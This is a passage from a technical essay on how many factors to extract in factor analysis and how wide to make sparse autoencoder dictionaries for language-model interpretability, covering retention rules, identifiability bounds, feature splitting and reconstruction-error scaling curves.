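Ralph and colleagues attribute the 21 factors to the large data set, but the way they applied the rule also contributed. They used the reduced matrix, whose eigenvalues can be negative. The fourteenth real eigenvalue was −0.0003 and the fourteenth random one was −0.046, so the software counted a fourteenth factor, although no factor can have a negative variance. If they had stopped at zero, they would have kept 13, which is still far too many to be useful. The rule keeps so many because, with 1,000 classes, the thresholds for the later factors are tiny. The eighth eigenvalue was only 0.27, but its threshold was 0.07.

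The count of five for Kaiser's rule also comes from a reduced matrix, on which a cutoff of 1 is too strict. Ralph and colleagues used a different estimate of the shared variances for parallel analysis, and six of the eigenvalues they list for it are above 1. Replacing the shared variances on the diagonal with ones can only raise the eigenvalues, so Kaiser's rule would have kept at least six factors on the full matrix. Part of the difference between the two rules' counts therefore comes from how they were run.

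Ralph and colleagues first tried seven factors, which explained 84 percent of the variance. One factor had large loadings on only two measurements, one meant to measure size and the other cohesion. They considered two measurements too few for a factor, so they reduced the number of factors to six. The two measurements then loaded on the factor for how much other classes use a class, which neither was meant to measure. The share of variance the model explained fell from 90 to 32 percent for one measurement and from 40 to 16 percent for the other. Ralph and colleagues deleted both, along with a third measurement that had loaded on the wrong factor. The final six factors matched the theory and explained 87 percent of the variance of the remaining 18 measurements. But that match is weak evidence for six factors, because the researchers had removed the measurements that didn't fit.

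### Merged factors and split factors

When an analyst extracts too few factors, the variables of a missing factor load on the factors that remain, as the two code measurements did. In the earlier example of six variables in two groups, with correlations of 0.5 within groups and 0.2 between them, each variable has a loading of 0.71 on its own factor and zero on the other. If the analyst extracts only one factor, the least-squares fit gives all six variables a loading of 0.57, which implies a correlation of 0.32 for every pair. A person who is high on one factor and low on the other then gets the same middling score on the merged factor as someone who is average on both.

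If the analyst extracts too many factors, a real factor may split. Suppose the correlation between groups is 0.4 and the analyst extracts three principal components and rotates them. Only two reflect a group of variables, so the third has to come from differences within a group. The first group may then divide into one component that is almost entirely V1, with a loading of 0.93, and another on which V2 and V3 load at 0.79. The population has no such division. The four smallest eigenvalues are equal, so chance determines which variable splits off.

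Methodologists usually consider too few factors the more serious error. In *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, Fava (1990) deliberately extracted the wrong number from simulated data. Leaving out even one factor lost much of the information, and each further omission lost more. Omitting factors harmed the results of maximum likelihood factor analysis more than those of principal component analysis. The two methods gave similar loadings when Fava extracted the right number or too many, but different ones when he extracted too few. Results with too many factors were stable as long as the variables had high loadings, but no condition he examined consistently kept results stable with too few. Fava and Velicer (1996) later examined underextraction in both methods in *The Effects of Underextraction in Factor and Component Analyses*.

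Another standard reference is Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch's *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis* (1996). Tong, Qu and Zhang cite it in *Comparison of the K1 Rule, Parallel Analysis, and the Bass-Ackward Method* (2024) for the finding that a missing factor causes substantial errors in the loadings of all the remaining factors. They also note that extracting too many factors can produce meaningless factors and make improper solutions more likely.

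Extracting too many factors is also easier to notice than extracting too few. A factor with only one or two large loadings looks suspicious, and an analyst can drop it, as Ralph and colleagues did, whereas a merged factor has many substantial loadings and looks normal. This is a good reason for a rule to err towards too many factors when the evidence is unclear, and it is why the comparison data method uses an unusually lenient significance level. But it justifies only an extra factor or two, not the 21 that Kaiser's rule keeps where there are six. An analyst who names every fragment of a split factor will report traits that do not exist.

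### Extracting one factor, then two, then three

An analyst can watch factors split by extracting several different numbers and comparing the solutions. Goldberg (2006), in *Doing it all Bass-Ackwards*, described a simple way to do this:

1. Extract one factor and calculate each person's score on it.
2. Extract two factors, rotate them, and calculate each person's scores on both.
3. Correlate these scores with the scores from the one-factor solution.
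4. Continue with three factors, four and so on, each time correlating the new scores with those from the level above.

The result is a diagram with one factor at the top, two below it and three below those. A factor that has a correlation near 1 with a factor on the next level has carried over unchanged, and one that has substantial correlations with two factors there has split. Researchers studying feature splitting in sparse autoencoders make a similar comparison between dictionaries of different widths. Goldberg recommended stopping when a level contains a factor on which no variable has its highest loading.

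In the six-variable example with a correlation of 0.4 between groups, the second level has one component for each group, and each correlates with the top component at 0.71. At the third level, one group's component carries over almost unchanged, and the other splits into the two fragments described above, which correlate with it at about 0.62 and 0.78. These correlations depend only on how the components are rotated at each level, so the analyst can calculate them without individual scores. Waller gives the general equations in *A general method for computing hierarchical component structures by Goldberg's Bass-Ackwards method*.

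Tong and colleagues applied the procedure to a classic dataset, the scores of 145 schoolchildren on 19 tests of spatial ability, verbal ability, speed and memory. Kaiser's rule kept four factors, the number the test designers intended, and parallel analysis kept two. The first five eigenvalues were 6.30, 1.95, 1.53, 1.49 and 0.94, so this looks like another case in which a strong first factor causes parallel analysis to miss later ones. The empirical Kaiser criterion, which allows for the first factor, gives four factors for these eigenvalues.

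Goldberg's stopping rule gave six factors. Tong and colleagues also tried stopping when a new factor has no correlation above a fixed cutoff with any factor on the level above. Here the number of factors depended almost entirely on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.9 gave one factor, 0.8 gave two, and the cutoffs below 0.4 that worked best in their simulations gave six or seven. The procedure is more useful for showing how solutions relate than for choosing between them.

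Critics also object to reading the diagram as a hierarchy of causes. Replication Index's *Goldberg's Fake Hierarchical Factor Analysis* calls the procedure a misleading way to study hierarchical structure, and the six-variable example supports this. The top component correlates at 0.71 with each of the two below it whether the groups correlate at 0.4 or at 0.01, so the diagram looks the same even when there is almost nothing for a general factor to explain. The diagram also shows a split on the third level that has no basis in the population.

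Later work tries to remove such artefacts. *Replicability-Gated Hierarchies*, a software guide, recommends splitting the sample in half and extracting factors from each half separately. The analyst then scores the whole sample with both sets of weights and keeps a level only if the matching scores correlate at close to 1. This should catch fragments that depend on chance, such as the one on V1. The test can show that an analyst has extracted too many factors, but not that there are enough, because it will not catch a merged factor that replicates well, as MAP's single intelligence factor did. *Improving hierarchical models of individual differences* (2024) correlates factors across all levels, instead of only neighbouring ones, and removes those that repeat a factor from another level.

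### Three, five, six or sixteen personality traits

Personality researchers have long disagreed about the number of factors. Hans Eysenck defended three broad traits: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a tendency to be hostile and impulsive). The Big Five, the most widely used model, has extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The HEXACO model of Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility. Raymond Cattell, who invented the scree test, measured sixteen factors.

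Some of these differences look like the merging and splitting in Goldberg's diagrams. Eysenck regarded low agreeableness and low conscientiousness as parts of psychoticism, so on his view the Big Five splits one factor in two, while someone who prefers five factors would say that he merged two. Cattell's sixteen traits are correlated, and factoring them again gives fewer, broader traits that resemble the Big Five. HEXACO's sixth factor differs from these cases because it emerged from studies of personality words in several languages. An analyst whose questionnaire contains few questions about honesty or greed may not find it, whichever rule they use.

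The number of factors therefore depends on the questions as well as the rule. The designers of the NEO-PI-R set out to measure the Big Five, and MAP and one version of parallel analysis unsurprisingly found five factors in it. Even then, the scales don't divide perfectly. In the data that Bollmann and colleagues used, the impulsiveness scale, which belongs to neuroticism, loaded slightly higher on extraversion (0.41) than on neuroticism (0.37).

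Some researchers no longer choose a single number of factors. For example, the RDocumentation page for a program that carries out Goldberg's procedure suggests extracting 3, 5 and 27 factors from a 135-question personality questionnaire and correlating the scores between these levels. The user can then work with three broad traits for one purpose and 27 narrow ones for another, and see how they are related.

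## Whether a correct number exists

An analyst who reports 3, 5 and 27 factors side by side does not have to say which number is correct. Many methodologists think no number is. Preacher and colleagues set out the argument for this view, then propose using retention rules to answer a different question.

### The argument of Cattell and Humphreys

The argument starts from the premise that every factor model is an approximation. Such a model represents each variable as a weighted sum of factors, with the same weights for everyone. But the relation between a factor and a variable is rarely linear, and the weights differ from person to person. A fully accurate model would probably be infinitely complex and accurate only at the moment of measurement.

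The next premise is that real data contain many minor factors. The factor model sets no minimum size for a factor. If every source of correlation counts, however weak, there can be more factors than variables. Lloyd Humphreys argued in 1964 that the true number is probably infinite, and Cattell concluded in 1966 that it is much larger than the number of variables. Cattell therefore told analysts to ask how many factors are worth keeping.

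One reply is that a finite true number may exist, but psychologists can't discover it with finite samples and simple models. This rejects the conclusion but leaves the analyst in the same position. Another is that the true number doesn't matter if the aim is to describe or predict. A college admissions test, for example, has to predict how students will do, whether or not its factors match real causes.

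Researchers who simulate data usually treat minor factors as error in the model. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* builds each variable from a few major factors, many minor ones and a unique part, and a rule succeeds if it counts only the major ones. In sampling studies, Humphreys et al. found that parallel analysis could still return the number of major factors on average, as long as the minor ones were small compared with sampling error, which is not the case in large samples.

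### Closest to the truth or most likely to replicate

Preacher and colleagues accept that no factor model is true, but they think an analyst can still look for the best number of factors for a stated purpose. One purpose is to find the approximately correct number, which they call quasi-true. A model with this many factors fits the population reasonably well, while a model with one fewer fits much worse and a model with one more fits hardly any better. The other purpose is to find the most replicable number, the one whose fitted model best predicts a new sample from the same population.

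The approximately correct number of factors can differ from the most replicable number because a fitted model has two kinds of error. Approximation error is the misfit that would remain if the analyst had measured the whole population. Estimation error comes from estimating the loadings from a limited sample. Adding a factor reduces approximation error but increases estimation error. The approximately correct number depends only on approximation error, while the most replicable number depends on the sum of the two.

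In the earlier example of six variables in two groups, with correlations of 0.5 within groups and 0.46 between them, a one-factor model has an approximation error of 0.019 and a two-factor model has none. Estimating q parameters from N people adds an error of roughly q/N, by the same reasoning that leads to AIC. The one-factor model has 12 parameters and the two-factor model has 17.

| People | Total error, one factor | Total error, two factors |
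|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.170 |
| 260 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

With 100 people, the one-factor model predicts better even though two factors generated the data, so an analyst who wants a model for prediction should prefer it.

Preacher and colleagues used simulated data to test which index suits which purpose. They compared AIC, BIC and two rules based on RMSEA. One rule keeps the smallest number of factors for which the estimated RMSEA is below 0.05. The other keeps the smallest number for which the lower end of the RMSEA's 90 percent confidence interval is below 0.05. The data had 9, 12 or 15 variables and samples of 100 to 3,000 people. The major factors accounted for 60 percent of the variance of the variables, and minor factors added enough misfit to give the model with the intended number of factors an RMSEA of exactly 0.05 in the population.

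The lower-bound rule was best at finding the approximately correct number, and it seldom kept too many factors at any sample size. The rule based on the estimate itself kept too many in samples of 100, the only size at which AIC did well. However, the design favours the lower-bound rule. If the population value is exactly 0.05, the lower end of the interval falls below 0.05 in about 95 percent of samples, whatever their size. With a population value of 0.08, the rule would have kept adding factors in large samples.

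The researchers found the most replicable number of factors by drawing a second sample from each population and checking which fitted model gave the new sample the highest likelihood. In samples of 100 people, this was usually the approximately correct number, and all four indices did well. In larger samples, the most replicable number rose, sometimes substantially, and AIC tracked it much better than the other indices. BIC was second best but kept too few factors.

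They also analysed a questionnaire on high school students' values, whose designers wrote its 30 questions to measure three things. They fitted models to data from a random half of the 425 students and tested the models on the other half.

| Factors | Lower end of RMSEA interval | Log-likelihood in the other half, compared with three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | −162.2 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0 |
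| 4 | 0.044 | +10.8 |
| 5 | 0.037 | +10.0 |
| 6 | 0.030 | +16.6 |
| 7 | 0.025 | +20.9 |
| 8 | 0.013 | +9.2 |
| 9 | 0.000 | −19.6 |

BIC selected three factors, the estimated RMSEA selected five, and AIC selected eight, while seven factors gave the best predictions. Preacher and colleagues take the lower-bound rule to favour three, but the lower bound with three factors is 0.051, so a strict reading gives four. Adding the third factor improved prediction by 162 points, and adding the next four improved it by only 21 in total. The case for at least three factors is strong, but the choice between four and eight could easily change with another random split. If the purposes conflict, Preacher and colleagues advise keeping the more replicable number, as long as the model fits acceptably and the factors are still interpretable.

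### Why Cattell's number does not fit into a factor model

An analyst who somehow knew Cattell's number could not use it. A factor model has non-negative degrees of freedom only if

(p − m)² ≥ p + m

The Ledermann bound requires (p − m)² ≥ p + m for a model with p variables and m factors. With 12 variables, 7 factors satisfy the bound (25 ≥ 19) but 8 do not (16 < 20). An eight-factor model would have 80 free parameters for 78 variances and covariances. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) shows that solving for m gives a limit of (2p + 1 − √(8p + 1))/2, or 86 factors for 100 variables.

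Walter Ledermann derived the bound in 1937 by counting equations, which does not prove that models with fewer factors have a unique solution. *Multi-Channel Factor Analysis* (2024) describes later work on uniqueness. An early condition guaranteed a unique solution when there were fewer than half as many factors as variables, so at most five factors for 12 variables. Alexander Shapiro then showed that almost all models below the bound have no other solution nearby, and Bekker and ten Berge later proved that they have no other solution anywhere. These results concern the shared and unique variances, so the factors can still be rotated. They also exclude special cases, such as models in which some variables depend on no factor. *When it counts* (2023) gives a stricter limit for these cases, which allows only four factors if 3 of the 12 variables depend on none.

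The bound also affects what "the true number of factors" can mean. Olav Reiersøl defined it in 1950 as the smallest number that reproduces the population covariances exactly. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) points out that if one number of factors works, infinitely many solutions with more factors work too, so the definition has to specify the smallest. This definition gives a useful answer if a small factor model is exactly true. But Shapiro proved in 1982 that unless m reaches the bound, m factors can reproduce only a negligible fraction of all possible covariance matrices. For 12 variables the bound is 7.6, so a matrix with no special structure needs at least eight factors.

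According to *Factor Models with Real Data* (2017), if a few factors generate a matrix, a small change to it almost always produces a matrix that so few factors can't reproduce. If Cattell is right about minor factors, they change the population matrix in this way, even without sampling error. Reproducing it exactly would then take at least 8 factors for 12 variables, 23 for 30 and 87 for 100, whatever the variables measure.

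Suppose that 1,000 causes influence 12 variables. The analyst can subtract the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix from each variance and call it unique variance. The remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, so 11 factors reproduce it exactly. The analyst therefore can't tell from the covariances whether there were 11 causes or 1,000, but can tell that a few factors account for most of the correlation. This is useful if there is a large gap between the major and minor factors, because many different cutoffs then give the same count.

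### How a sparse dictionary escapes the bound

For an activation vector with 768 entries, the Ledermann bound is 729 factors, but the widest GPT-2 Small dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained had 98,304 latents. A sparse autoencoder can exceed the bound because it is fitted to the activation vectors themselves rather than to their covariances. The number of covariances depends only on the number of variables, so measuring more people in a factor analysis never adds another equation. In a sparse dictionary, each additional activation vector provides d numbers and adds only k unknown activations, where d is the number of entries in the vector and k is the number of active latents. With 768 entries, 98,304 latents and k = 40, about 104,000 vectors provide as many numbers as there are unknowns, including the entries of the dictionary. Like Ledermann's argument, this only counts equations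 and unknowns, and it leaves out the problem of finding which latents are active.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that every data vector is exactly

x = Wz

where W has n columns, one for each latent, and at most k entries of z are not zero. Suppose that another dictionary with n columns also reproduces all the data with at most k active latents. Under two conditions, it must have the same directions as W, apart from their order and scaling.

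The first condition, called the spark condition, is that two different sets of activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, never give the same x. It requires every group of 2k directions to be linearly independent. Three directions in a plane meet it for k = 1 if no two are parallel, but not for k = 2, because most points in the plane can then come from any of the three pairs. Spreading the directions out does not help. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three directions at equal angles sum to zero, so activating all three equally gives the same x as activating none.

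Almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if d is at least 2k, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. When d is 768, k can be as large as 384, and the dictionaries of Leask and colleagues used about 40. With noise, the directions also have to be far enough from dependence, a property called incoherence. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that the error in the recovered directions is at most a constant times the noise, but the constant grows as the spaces spanned by different groups of latents become harder to tell apart. For random directions, d has to exceed only a constant times k log(n/k), so a modest increase in d allows a much wider dictionary.

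The second condition is variety in the data. If k = 1, every data point lies on one of n lines through the origin. An alternative dictionary needs a direction on each line, and since it has only n directions, it must match the original. If k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of latents. The plane for latents 1 and 2 meets the plane for latents 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of latent 1. The proof for larger k repeats this step and requires enough data from each combination of latents to rule out an alternative dictionary that fits some points with one group of directions and some with another.

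The theorem assumes a very large amount of data. Hillar and Sommer's strongest version needs k times the square of the number of possible combinations of k active latents. With 16 latents and three active, there are 560 combinations, so it needs 940,800 samples. If the samples are random, about 45,000 give a unique answer with 95 percent probability. With 98,304 latents and 40 active, there are more than 10¹⁵¹ combinations, which no data set could cover. Garfinkle and Hillar reduced the number of combinations that must occur, but their bound is still impractically large at this size. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and far less data was enough in small experiments.

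Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the 16-latent case with eight dimensions and 50,000 samples. They matched each learned direction to a true one and averaged the absolute cosines between them, so 1 means perfect recovery. A TopK autoencoder with the correct width and k scored 0.97. A standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 0.63, even though random directions in eight dimensions already overlap a good deal. The theorem covers every dictionary that fits the data perfectly with k active latents, but a training method may not find one. On language model activations, two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights agreed at about 0.80.

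### Sparsity replaces rotation with a choice of L0

Factor analysts can rotate their factors without changing the fit, but rotating a sparse dictionary would make it less sparse. If two latents are usually active one at a time, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both new latents active on every input that activated only one before. The rotated dictionary breaks the limit on k, so the theorem excludes it.

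Zeros can also remove the freedom to rotate in factor analysis, but they have to be in the loadings. Sturma's *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* gives an example with five socio-economic variables and two factors, where two variables depend only on the first factor and one only on the second. These three zeros fix all the loadings up to their signs. In an SAE, the zeros are in the latents' activations, so a latent can affect every entry of the activation vector as long as it is active on few inputs. Zeros in the loadings do not always remove the freedom to rotate. Among 64,166 possible patterns of zeros with up to nine variables and four factors, Sturma's extended criterion confirms uniqueness for about a third.

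The drawback of using sparsity is that the researcher has to choose k, or L0, as well as the width. Suppose that every input has one of ten topics and one of ten tones, each with its own direction and a fixed strength. A dictionary of 20 latents with two active per input reproduces all the inputs exactly, and so does a dictionary of 100 latents with one active per input, where each latent stands for one combination of topic and tone. The correct width is 20 if k = 2 and 100 if k = 1.

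If the topic and tone directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for two separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for a single combined latent. Given enough latents, training with this penalty will therefore favour the combinations over the simpler dictionary.

### Features that occur together, nest or lie on a curve

Real features may not be as varied as the theorem requires. Garfinkle and Hillar's version needs a set of combinations in which no latent always appears with the same other latent. Two features that always occur together break this condition. If their strengths vary independently, the data fill part of a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane can reproduce the data, so rotation is again possible for these two features. If their strengths are always in proportion, the data lie on a single line and one latent is enough.

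A hierarchy also breaks the condition, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Suppose a network represents every dog by one direction and adds a second, perpendicular direction for labradors. A dictionary with these two directions reproduces the data, with both latents active on labradors. Another dictionary of the same size has one latent for labradors, whose direction is the sum of the original two, and one for all other dogs. It also reproduces the data, but with only one latent active at a time, so a researcher judging by reconstruction and sparsity would prefer it, even though the network doesn't represent dogs that way.

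Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that this preference is general for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active, unless the two directions are identical. The absence of nested latents is therefore not evidence that the network lacks nested features. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations on text like its training data. Some pairs were nested on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so a dictionary that is optimal for one kind of text may not be optimal for another.

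Features that lie on a curve cause a different problem. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Three latents spaced equally around the circle can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active. But any rotation of the three works equally well, because two active latents in a plane violate the spark condition. Wider dictionaries also keep lowering the L1 penalty. Halfway between two neighbouring latents, the penalty is 2 with three latents, 1.41 with four, 1.08 with eight and 1.02 with 16, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Dorrell shows that in general a wide enough dictionary gives each ray of the data its own latent, but a circle has infinitely many rays, so no finite width is enough.

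### A unique dictionary at every width

Even if all its conditions hold, Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size, and it assumes that a dictionary of that size generated the data. Finding a unique best dictionary at one width doesn't confirm this assumption. When only one latent is active and its strength is fixed, fitting a dictionary resembles sorting points into clusters. Most data sets have one best division into five clusters and another into six, and neither has to reflect real groups.

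Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers cases where the researcher chooses the wrong width. They prove that a dictionary smaller than the true one can't reproduce the data within a small enough error. A larger one can, but the theorem then guarantees the recovery of fewer of the true directions. If the theorem's conditions hold for a collection in which each of 100 latents occurs in three combinations, a dictionary with 110 latents must contain at least 80 of the true directions, while one with 150 might contain none.

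The correct width can be defined as the smallest one that reproduces the data with k active latents, much like Reiersøl's definition for factors. It has a similar weakness, because if activations are only approximately sparse sums, the smallest width depends on how much error the researcher accepts as well as on k. Dorrell reaches a related conclusion for the L1 objective. An additional latent stops helping once no data point has a reconstruction error above λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, so the width at which splitting ends depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

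The data can still determine the width if they have a simple enough shape. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents ever became active, one for each arm. Activations can't be negative, so each of the two lines in the cross needed two latents. Counting the active latents would therefore give the number of arms, which is twice the number of lines.

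## How reconstruction error falls as a dictionary widens

A researcher does not know the shape of a language model's activations in advance, but can train SAEs of several widths and plot their reconstruction errors. The curves that researchers have fitted fall smoothly, without the elbow that analysts look for in a scree plot, where a steep fall levels off. The width at an elbow would be a natural choice.

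### Widths that researchers have used

The widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 had 131,072 latents. In 2024 Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The widest had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still active after training, according to Gao and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report that all three dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations.

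Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 in the same year. They also trained many smaller TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, with different widths n and numbers of active latents k, and fitted the curve

error = A × n^(−a) + B

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits the error, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, with the formula An^(−a) + B. Here n is the dictionary's width, and A, a and B all depend on k, the number of latents active at once. The error approaches B as the dictionary widens. With k = 32, B is about 0.20 and a is 0.16, so doubling the width removes 11 percent of the error above B. With k = 128, B is about 0.18 and a is 0.22, so doubling the width removes 14 percent.

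Gao and colleagues warn against choosing a width by reconstruction error. A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from for each input, so it can reach a lower error without describing the network any better. Computation is a more practical limit. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for a dictionary of n latents grew roughly as n^0.65, so doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. It also doubles the number of weights, so the total computation roughly triples. Even the dictionary of 16 million latents left out a lot. With its reconstructions in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computation.

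Recent collections of SAEs use widths that are round numbers or fixed multiples of the activation dimension. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have SAEs with about 64,000 and one million. These widths are the same for all five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, although Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. Google's instructions for one of the models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000 latents and link to a website where users can get a qualitative sense of the features at each width.

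Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, released in May 2026, makes the dictionary 16 times as wide as the activation vector for most of its models, according to *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*. A suite for a later Qwen model, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, makes it eight times as wide. A fixed multiple keeps the dictionary in proportion to the activation vector, but nobody knows whether the number of features grows in the same proportion.

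*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses measurements to choose the width of sparse dictionaries, which it applies to the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. In trial runs with the larger of two sparsity settings, doubling the width improved the reconstruction but also increased the share of latents that were rarely active. The researcher still has to weigh the better reconstruction against the larger share of rarely active latents.

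### A curve without an elbow

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an error curve for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an earlier Google model. A fair comparison of widths requires a similar L0 at each, so they chose the SAEs with L0 closest to 60. (Hatua and colleagues instead keep the training settings fixed as they vary the width, which allows L0 to change too.) The fitted curve is

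unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

| Width | Unexplained variance | Part above the floor | Reduction from doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 65,536 | 0.267 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width removes 20 percent of the reconstruction error above the floor, whatever the starting width. Halving that part of the error therefore takes about nine times as many latents. The gains shrink steadily as the dictionary widens, without a sudden drop at any width.

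The curve may still seem to bend on ordinary axes, but the position of the bend depends on the range of widths plotted, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. If a researcher plots widths ten times as large and rescales the axes to fit, the part above the floor traces the same curve, and the bend appears at a width ten times as large. Using a formula to find the elbow doesn't remove this dependence. The acceleration factor, for example, is a formula that locates the sharpest bend in a scree plot. If each dictionary is twice as wide as the one before, it always selects the second-narrowest dictionary the researcher trained.

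The floor is not a good guide either, because it is an extrapolation. The widest SAE at this layer has about a million latents, and its error is still 0.033 above the fitted floor. By the formula, an SAE would need about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the floor. Small measurement errors could also move the floor considerably, because other floors may fit the data almost as well. For example, a curve with a floor of 0.15 and an exponent of 0.20 can match the fitted curve at both 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents and differ from it by only about 0.005 at the widths in between.

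### The variance that remains

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. If this consisted entirely of features that the dictionary had no room for, that would be a reason to keep widening the dictionary. To test this, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map for each SAE from the activation vector x to the error x − x̂. This split the error into a linear part that the map could predict and a nonlinear remainder.

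At the middle layers of two Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error stayed about the same size as the dictionary widened, so almost all of the improvement came from the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the SAE itself introduces. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Both differences are consistent with their suggestion, but small.

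The fitted error curve levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain at any width. A researcher therefore can't choose a width by widening the dictionary until the linear part disappears. One possible reason for the remaining error is that activations include a dense component, which a sum of a few directions can't capture. Gao and colleagues also suspected unstructured noise in the activations, and their experiment with Gaussian data supports this.

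The remaining error affects what the network does. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction, Gemma's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Tokens that a narrow SAE reconstructs badly also tend to be difficult for a wide one. Using a better method to choose which latents to activate in the same dictionaries reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

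The training data also affect how much variance an SAE leaves unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on text from a single domain with Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma models. The specialized SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every L0. A floor fitted to one set of SAEs is therefore not a fixed property of the network.

### New features or finer tiling

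The error curve also doesn't show whether additional latents represent features that a narrower dictionary missed or improve the approximation of a feature it already had. The second case can happen when a feature lies on a curve or curved surface, known as a feature manifold, such as the circle for time of day in the previous section. Researchers call it tiling when a dictionary covers one such feature with more and more latents.

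Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the division between the two uses as an allocation problem. In their model, feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of inputs and adds a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it does, where nᵢ is the number of latents the dictionary devotes to that feature. Training divides the n latents among the features to minimize the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). The model makes the simplifying assumptions that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

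If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and a dictionary of n latents learns the n most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is also proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from the missing features falls as a power law, n^−α, simply because each new feature is rarer than the last.

Now suppose that one common feature is a manifold whose loss falls as t^−β, where t is the number of latents tiling it. One more latent on the manifold reduces the loss by an amount proportional to t^−(1+β), and one more new feature reduces it by an amount proportional to i^−(1+α). In the best allocation these gains are equal, so the number of features found grows in proportion to

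t^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, this power is less than 1, and tiling takes up a growing share of the dictionary as it widens. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the power is 0.8, so when the number of latents on the manifold grows 10 times, the number of features captured grows only 6.3 times. In a simulation with α = 0.5, a much smaller β and a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

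The total loss follows a power law in both cases, and its exponent is the smaller of α and β. A researcher therefore can't tell from a smooth error curve whether the dictionary is learning new features or tiling old ones.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling dominates in real SAEs, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They did find a reason to doubt it. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the origin, the SAEs did not tile the manifolds, and their loss stopped falling early. If features in real networks vary in strength like this, extra latents would go mainly to new features.

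### Curvature and the error at each layer

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *The Geometric Wall* that geometry affects real SAEs. They fitted error curves at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 of Google's SAEs. At each layer they also measured the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they vary locally) and curvature (how far they depart from a flat surface). Error fell more slowly with width at layers where both were high. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81 percent.

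All of these quantities change with depth, so depth might explain the relationship. To check, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted the exponents of those layers from the remaining ones. When they left a gap between the held-out layers and the layers used for prediction, each geometric measure predicted the exponents better than any function of depth they tried.

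Curvature and intrinsic dimension also rise together in the Gemma models, so the researchers created 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell, and curvature explained 9 percent. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51 percent and intrinsic dimension 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Zaher and colleagues attribute the error on curved surfaces to the flatness of the subspace that contains any combination of k directions, which leaves error where the surface bends away from it.

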